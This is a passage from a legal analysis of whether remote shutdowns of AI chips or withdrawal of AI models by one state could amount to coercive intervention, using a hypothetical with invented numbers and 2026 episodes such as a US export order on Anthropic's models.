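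The factor about legitimate concerns does not match the customary rule either, since that rule makes no exception for good reasons. The factor does protect the EU's own practice, because the EU often justifies sanctions with the kinds of concerns the preamble recognises, which include peace, human rights, the environment and climate change. A could fairly ask whether the EU would accept the same threshold for European measures. Until the EU has used the instrument, or had a similar one used against it, there is little practice to show how seriously it takes the rule.

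### Measuring a loss of compute

The EU's factors are about trade, but a court could adapt them fairly easily to chips. It would first need to know what share of B's computing power had stopped. Counting chips can mislead, because one new accelerator (a processor specialised for AI) may do the work of several old ones. The court should also count capacity that B rents abroad, if B can still use it.

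A brief shutdown can do more lasting harm to public services than to AI training. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a run interrupted for two days can usually resume from the last copy, but an ambulance service cannot go back and answer the emergency calls it missed. Losing a small share of the country's chips for an hour could therefore be severe if ambulance dispatch depended on those chips and nothing could replace them.

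How long the loss lasts depends on A and on how quickly B can buy other chips. Supply is very concentrated. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million of the 3.85 million data-centre GPUs sold in 2023, or 98 per cent. According to a 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. These figures are getting old, and Nvidia's rivals have expanded since. The first figure also leaves out the AI chips that Google designs for itself.

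Waiting times for chips vary with demand. UBS analysts estimated in early 2024 that buyers waited three to four months for an Nvidia H100, down from eight to eleven months during 2023. Those buyers had a willing seller. If A has cut B off, B has to wait for another maker's chips and then adapt its software to them. Even a second supplier may not help if A can block its sales too, as the United States claims the power to do for chips made abroad with American tools.

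Reversibility can support either side's argument. A lock that A can lift does less lasting harm than permanent damage, but it also makes a demand effective, because A can offer to lift it if B changes its policy. If A has destroyed B's chips, it has less to offer in return.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that B has 200,000 accelerators, and that A can disable 180,000 of them, or 90 per cent. Public services need 30,000 of the 200,000, a national training programme uses 40,000, and private companies use the other 130,000. These numbers are invented to compare a shutdown that is almost certainly too mild with one that is about as severe as possible.

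| | Mild shutdown | Severe shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chips disabled | 10,000 (5 per cent) | 180,000 (90 per cent) |
| Duration | Two days | Open-ended, with two years to replace the chips |
| Computing lost | 20,000 chip-days | 65.7 million chip-days |
| Share of B's capacity | 0.03 per cent of one year | 45 per cent of two years |

A chip-day is one chip working for one day. The figure for the severe shutdown assumes that replacements arrive at a steady rate over the two years, so that on average half of the 180,000 chips are missing. If they all arrived at the end, the loss would double. Even with steady replacement, B loses more than 3,000 times as much computing in the severe shutdown as in the mild one.

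If A threatens the mild shutdown unless B repeals a tax, B can ask a few companies to wait while urgent work runs on their chips. Nobody would expect a government to give up a tax to avoid this, so on the severity view there is no coercion by demand. The answer changes if A presents the two-day shutdown as a sample of what it can do, because coercion by demand depends on the harm threatened as well as the harm done. B then has to weigh the loss of all 180,000 chips.

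If A imposes the same two-day loss without a demand, the effect depends on which 10,000 chips stop. If they all belong to the training programme, the whole run may halt, but it resumes about two days later and B still gets its model. B has not lost control of anything important. If the chips run the systems that count votes, and A shuts them down on election day, B has a strong claim despite the tiny percentage.

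The severe shutdown leaves B with 20,000 working chips. Even if the government requisitions them all, its public services are 10,000 short and the training programme has none. The threat of such a loss would put enormous pressure on almost any government. On the severity view, A's use of that threat to demand repeal of the tax would be coercive even if its method were lawful, such as closing accounts at data centres in its own territory.

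No demand is necessary if loss of control is itself a form of coercion. A has taken away B's ability to carry out its decisions on the training programme and on several public services, and could not plausibly deny that it meant to. Under the Dutch definition, though, B would still have no claim, however severe the loss, unless A wanted to change B's behaviour.

The severity view matters most when A merely refuses to sell new chips unless B repeals the tax. Suppose a chip lasts five years, so 36,000 of the 180,000 wear out each year. If B needs two years to find another supplier, it will have lost 72,000 chips by then, or 36 per cent of its total. That loss is heavy, but slow enough for B to protect its hospitals and look for other suppliers. A court could reasonably decide either way. If it found coercion, A could still stop selling to B for its own reasons, but could not use the threat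 of stopping to control B's tax law.

### Whether B chose its dependence

A might reply that B alone is to blame for its dependence. B could have bought from several makers, kept a reserve or built its own chips, but it preferred the best hardware at the lowest price. A could argue that B's purchasing decisions should not limit what A may do with its exports.

B chose to buy the chips, but it did not thereby agree to take orders from whoever controls them. Invading a country is just as unlawful when that country has chosen to be vulnerable by keeping a small army. B may not have had much choice anyway in a market where one company ships nearly all the GPUs. If B's government relied on the maker's public assurance that its chips contain no kill switch, it did not knowingly accept the risk of one.

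In the Demand case, A is in an especially poor position to make this argument, because A cannot insist that B depend on it and then hold that dependence against B.

B's choices can still affect the outcome. If B accepted cheaper chips under a contract that clearly allowed A to end support after five years, losing support in the sixth year is part of the bargain, and B has a weak claim that the loss is severe. B's conduct after the shutdown also matters, because international law can reduce compensation when an injured state unreasonably fails to limit its own loss. If B could have replaced its chips in six months but did nothing for two years, A should not have to pay for the last eighteen months.

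### Rich states and poor states

If the severity of a loss depends on the target's situation, State A could shut down the same number of chips in two countries and break the law in only one of them. Losing 10,000 chips might have little effect on a rich country with chips from four makers, but 10,000 chips might be all that a poor country's government has.

On the severity view, a country that keeps a large reserve of chips loses some legal protection, which seems to conflict with the view that a threat need not succeed. To partly reconcile the two views, a court should ask how bad the loss would be, not whether the government was brave enough to accept it. It could also judge severity by what A expected when it acted, so that A could not benefit from a reserve it didn't know about. Even so, the same act will sometimes be lawful against one state and unlawful against another.

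That result seems reasonable, since a rule about pressure should take account of how much the target depends on what it loses. Closing one port may only inconvenience a country with thirty, but it would be a disaster for a country with no other. Wealth is a poor guide to dependence. A rich state that runs its tax system, courts and hospitals on foreign chips may have far more to lose than a poor state that has hardly begun to use AI. The relevant facts are how much B relies on the chips and how soon it can manage without them.

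A can usually find this out, at least roughly, since a government that controls the licences probably knows how many chips it is stopping. If A does not know what the chips are for, it can ask before it acts.

### Whether the threshold is too vague

The severity view sets no numerical threshold. B might lose 30 per cent of its chips for three weeks, which falls between losing 5 per cent for two days and losing 90 per cent indefinitely, and no government has said whether that would be severe enough. The same problem arises in older disputes. For years, Greece obstructed its northern neighbour's entry into NATO because it objected to the name Macedonia. A country may choose its own name, and staying outside an alliance can be a serious loss for a small state. In 2011, the International Court of Justice held that Greece's objection to its neighbour's membership broke an agreement between the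 two, but the case was not about intervention, so the court did not say whether the pressure was severe enough to be coercive.

Vagueness alone is not a sufficient reason to reject the view, since international law already distinguishes armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their gravity, and states manage to argue about particular cases. Germany's advice not to assume coercion prematurely suggests setting the threshold high. A high threshold would not prohibit most hard bargaining, but it would leave B without a remedy for many painful losses.

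Governments could also make the test more precise. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 policy paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, proposes that the EU publish indicators for its measurable factors, and that the Commission be required to open an examination when they are crossed. For chips, the indicators might include the percentage of national computing power lost and the number of days an essential service was down. A would then know in advance which shutdowns were likely to bring a complaint.

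Even with better indicators, deciding whether a state has been coerced would still be political. GTPO counted 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest affected seven states, but a finding of coercion needs the votes of at least fifteen. The victims therefore always depend on governments that have suffered little and may fear retaliation. The paper proposes that the Commission make the finding instead. Outside the EU there is usually no such body, so B would have to judge the severity of its own loss and bear the risk of being wrong. If B lost 30 per cent of its chips for three weeks, it would be safer to argue that disabling machines on its territory violated its sovereignty than to argue that it was coerced, because the sovereignty claim depends much less on how many machines stopped.

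## What states have said about technology cutoffs

State B would have a stronger claim of intervention if governments had called earlier technology cutoffs unlawful. They have complained about several, sometimes bitterly. But a complaint is evidence of opinio juris only if the government says the cutoff was unlawful. A minister who calls a cutoff reckless or unfriendly is objecting to a policy, and states object to many things they accept are lawful.

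### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Fable 5 was built on Mythos, with safeguards to keep the public from using its powerful hacking abilities.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. The Commerce Department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

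Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working, as the company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Officials said they acted because another company, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

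On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a selected group of American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

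Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the order's likely basis in American law plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an "export". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented. Neither article considers international law, and the government may not have considered it either. S&P Global (2026) reported that the order had no interagency review, because the official in charge of export controls said none was required. The order is therefore weak evidence that the United States believes international law permits such cutoffs.

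### What the allies said

The order applied to allies as well as rivals. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The European Commission's response came closest to a legal objection. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that such emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Discrimination is a common complaint in trade law, but Regnier cited no treaty. The order also treated all foreign countries alike, so it would have been hard to argue that the United States had favoured one trading partner over another.

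President Macron of France called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" and the limits a "bad thing", according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney was milder, saying "Nobody’s done anything wrong in this situation" and that the mistake would be to keep relying on so few models, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

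A court should not treat Carney's remark as a considered Canadian view of the non-intervention rule. State A could quote it as evidence that Canada thought the order lawful, and a head of government's public statements normally carry weight. But Carney was talking to reporters about the risks of dependence, and by "nobody" he may have meant the companies involved.

Other politicians spoke of sovereignty. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said Britain could not continue like this "and remain sovereign". Neither was in government, and both described a loss of power rather than a breach of law. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* noted that many of those who spoke out did not mention the United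 States directly.

The allies asked for access in private. Britain lobbied for an exemption, although a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one (City AM, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Brussels also held talks with the White House (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). At the G7 summit in Evian, Macron led discussions about giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026).

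The European Commission, France, Canada and Britain did not accuse the United States of unlawful intervention in any of their reported statements. Another government may have done so with little publicity. China would be the most likely, but no such Chinese statement is known.

### Whether the order was intervention

The order was not coercion by demand, because the US government made its requests to Anthropic, before and after the order, and not to foreign governments. The talks with allies could have changed this. If the US government had told the British government that British users would get Fable 5 back once Britain repealed its digital services tax, it would have made a demand about a matter Britain may decide freely.

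Coercion by loss of control is also hard to establish, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. The company withdrew a service, but chips in French and Canadian data centres worked as well on 13 June as on 11 June, and their owners could use them to run other models. Losing models of this kind could still set back a country's cyber defences, since Anthropic had allowed 200 institutions in 15 countries to use an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities.

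The order also named no country. It applied equally to France, Japan and Brazil, for example, which makes it difficult to infer an intention to take control of some decision away from any one of them. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, argues that the order was a hasty response to a security flaw, and that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies had less self-destructive ways to do it. The argument is persuasive about motive, although a government can intend an effect even if it also harms its own companies.

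On the severity view, a finding of intervention is harder to support because the loss lasted less than three weeks and left Anthropic's weaker models available. The United States very probably did not intervene in any ally's affairs, which may be why no ally said that it had.

A chip shutdown with the same stated purpose could be legally different. Suppose the Commerce Department had ordered Nvidia to send a signal stopping every AI chip outside the United States until engineers fixed a security flaw. The order would still contain no demand and name no country. But it would disable other countries' property on their own territory, so they could complain of a violation of sovereignty. They could also argue that the United States knew the order would stop their hospitals and defence systems.

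### The International Criminal Court's email

In an earlier dispute, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court, not the company, had decided to disconnect him.

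Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected that testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose Microsoft's service entirely. If that is right, the court decided under threat. The corrected account is closer to the Demand case than the original reports were, because it includes a condition and a penalty for refusing.

The non-intervention rule still does not fit well, because the court is an international organisation, not a state. The court's member states could argue that joining it was a foreign policy choice and that the United States was punishing them for it. That argument would be weak, since the sanctions did not stop any state from being a member. It is also unclear how far the United States was responsible for the warning. American sanctions restricted dealings with Khan, but Microsoft may have threatened the whole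 court out of caution.

In February 2025, 79 of the court's member states issued a joint statement against the sanctions. They defended the court's independence and warned that the sanctions could damage the international rule of law. This was closer to a legal objection than anything the allies said about Anthropic, but it concerned the court's authority, and the signatories did not claim that the United States had intervened in their own affairs.

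The sanctions have since had a similar effect on at least one judge, Nicolas Guillou, a French member of the court who has no access to American digital services, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026). France could complain that the United States is mistreating a French national. To complain of intervention, it would have to show that the United States was using Guillou to coerce France, but he serves the court independently of the French government.

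The council also recalls that Adobe, an American software company, suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 because of an executive order. The United States had singled out Venezuela and wanted political change there. In 2020, Venezuela asked the International Criminal Court to investigate American sanctions as crimes against humanity. But it was challenging the sanctions as a whole, so its complaint is part of the wider dispute about economic pressure and has little to do with software in particular.

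### The promise not to degrade GPS

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal, which other countries also used, less accurate than the military one so that enemies could not use it for precise targeting. President Clinton ended this practice, called Selective Availability, in May 2000. In 2007 the government committed to building future satellites without the capability.

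These decisions are the best precedent for a promise not to use a technological chokepoint, and removing the capability is more reassuring than a promise alone. Since 1994 the United States has also told the UN's civil aviation agency that it would give at least six years' notice before ending the civilian GPS service. An equivalent promise for AI chips would give B time to replace its hardware.

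The GPS commitment does not show that degrading a foreign country's technology is unlawful. The United States presented it as a policy that would benefit civilian users and business, not as a legal duty. When President Clinton announced in 2000 that the United States would stop degrading civilian GPS signals, he also said it could still deny the signal in a particular region if its security was threatened.

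A government can bind itself by making a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its statements showed an intention to be bound. If A publicly promised never to disable exported chips and meant the promise to be binding, B could rely on it without proving a rule of customary law. Chavez notes that access to American cloud and AI services remains discretionary. When the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June 2026, its top digital official asked for guarantees of future access to chips and models but, Reiners reports, got none.

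### Europe's technology sovereignty package

The European Commission had already decided to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers before the Anthropic order. In early June 2026 it presented a technology sovereignty package, intended partly to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch". The package would also greatly expand European data centres and chip production. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that Europe wants to "make its own choices" and avoid risky dependence on one company or foreign country.

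The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, a central part of the package, would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. The lowest level would require the infrastructure to be in the EU, and the highest would require the whole supply chain to be free of interference from outside the EU. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, and some would have to replace foreign services with European ones.

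Chavez objects that a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software and updates, so changing the owner does not remove the ability to shut it down remotely. The French AI and Digital Council notes that hosting an American service on French soil would not prevent a shutdown either. Only the highest level of the proposed act would really deal with B's problem, but Europe does not yet make chips that could replace Nvidia's at scale.

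Virkkunen's phrase about choices resembles the wording of *Nicaragua*, but she was describing an industrial policy. The package does not accuse any government of breaking the law, and it is consistent with either view of the rule. The Commission might want Europe to protect itself because it thinks a remote shutdown would be lawful, or because it thinks a state might carry one out even though it would be unlawful.

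For a European statement about the law, B should look instead to the preamble of the Anti-Coercion Instrument.

### China's questions for Nvidia

China has raised the possibility of remote chip shutdown more directly than Europe. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to sell in China within American export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

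Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence that they did. The regulator based its questions on Chinese laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. It asked Nvidia to prove that the chips were safe and did not accuse the United States of intervention. Since nobody had shut down any H20 chips, a claim of intervention would have required at least a threat to shut them down.

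China's silence about intervention is notable because it often accuses other governments of interfering in its internal affairs. It has done so over a British visa scheme for people from Hong Kong and over the award of the Nobel Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Most Western lawyers would say neither was coercive. Yet when the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, China brought a case at the World Trade Organization and did not invoke the non-intervention rule. It also did not speak of interference in 2019, when the US Treasury called it a currency manipulator.

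Scholars of Chinese practice have found that China's non-intervention doctrine varies depending on who interferes with whom, in what context and for what purpose. China objects most strongly to interference in what it calls its core interests, including Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, and to criticism of its human rights record. It is much more willing to treat economic disputes as matters for trade law. It has accepted World Trade Organization rulings on parts of its censorship system but rejected recommendations on censorship from a UN human rights review, though only the trade rulings are binding.

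China's conduct is also inconsistent with its broad statements. After the Nobel award it imposed new health checks on Norwegian salmon, and Norway's share of the Chinese salmon market fell from over 80 per cent to 25 per cent. Other governments, including the United States, also apply the rule selectively. This limits the doctrine's use to B, because custom has to bind states generally. B could rely on a Chinese statement that the rule protects China's core interests only if the same reasoning protected B against China.

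China's statements on AI have become sharper. In July 2026, American officials called for investigations into whether Chinese companies had copied American models through distillation (training one model on another's answers). China's commerce ministry said that threats of sanctions lacked factual and legal grounds and amounted to "AI hegemony" (Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026)). This objection was at least partly legal, but it concerned possible sanctions on companies, and "legal grounds" could refer to several bodies of law, including trade rules.

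### Two United Nations texts from 2015

In January 2015, China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN General Assembly a proposed code of conduct for information security, whose language fits chip shutdown much better. States accepting it would try to secure their supply chains so that others could not exploit a dominant position in technology to undermine a state's "right to independent control" of technology products and services. The code expressly mentioned dominance in core technologies, a term that would easily cover AI chips.

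B could use the clause to show that more than a decade ago six governments regarded technological dependence as a threat to sovereign rights. But in it they asked states to protect themselves against a dominant supplier, and did not directly forbid the supplier to exploit its position. They put interference in other states' internal affairs in a separate clause, so they did not plainly equate the two. The code was also voluntary. Western governments opposed it, mainly because they feared it would justify censorship, and the General Assembly never adopted it.

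Later that year, government experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on norms for state conduct in cyberspace. One norm is that states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain and seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions" in technology products. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. This norm is more useful to B than the code because both of the main rivals in AI accepted it.

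A secret kill switch in an exported chip is a good example of a harmful hidden function. If A's government ordered a chip maker to install one, A would be doing what states should prevent under the norm. An offline licence that A described in the sales contract would not be hidden, even if B later regretted agreeing to it. The norm also doesn't apply easily to a maker that stops sending updates, because stopping updates involves no hidden function.

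The experts described their norms as voluntary and non-binding, and listed non-intervention separately, among the principles of international law that states must observe when they use information technology. A could argue that the experts would not have needed a voluntary norm if customary law already prohibited hidden functions. B could answer that governments often repeat in political texts what the law already requires. Both arguments are reasonable, so the norm does not settle whether using a hidden switch is intervention. But the norm makes it harder for A to claim that installing one was normal commercial practice.

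### How protest and silence count towards custom

In its 2018 conclusions on identifying custom, the International Law Commission said that a failure to react over time may be evidence that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A could argue that the Anthropic order met both conditions, since America's allies knew about it within hours and it affected them directly. They criticised it publicly but did not call it unlawful.

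The argument is weak. The allies were trying to get access back, and accusing the United States of a serious international wrong would not have helped them. The order also lasted only 18 days, and one short episode is too little to show a failure to react "over time". At most, the allies' silence suggests that they do not regard withdrawing a foreign-hosted service, without making any demand, as intervention. It does not show that they would accept the disabling of chips in their own data centres.

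A better comparison is the attack on Viasat, an American satellite company. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, operators lost their remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines. The EU blamed Russia in May 2022 and strongly condemned the attack. It said that such behaviour was contrary to what UN members expected of responsible states, but did not call the attack a prohibited intervention.

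Equipment had stopped working on EU territory, so the EU had a much better basis for a legal complaint than it did in June 2026. Its choice of words is a setback for B. But governments often condemn cyber operations without naming the rule they think another state has broken, so the wording is not an admission that the attack was lawful. Governments may want to keep their options open, or to avoid committing to a rule that could restrict their own operations.

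Efforts to reduce dependence on foreign technology are even weaker evidence of customary law. Building a European cloud could in principle be state practice, but Europe is not building data centres out of a sense of legal obligation.

Abstention also proves a custom only if states abstain because they feel obliged to (opinio juris), as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927. B therefore cannot show a duty not to disable another country's AI chips just by pointing out that no government is publicly known to have done so on a large scale. Governments have so far had other reasons to leave each other's chips running, such as the lack of a working licence lock and the wish to keep selling chips.

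Because there is so little state practice, the first large shutdown would have more effect on the law than usual. If B protested only that A had been unfair, A could later cite the protest as evidence that B had no legal objection. B should therefore invoke the non-intervention rule and its own territorial sovereignty in its first note to A, publish the note, and ask other governments whether they agree.
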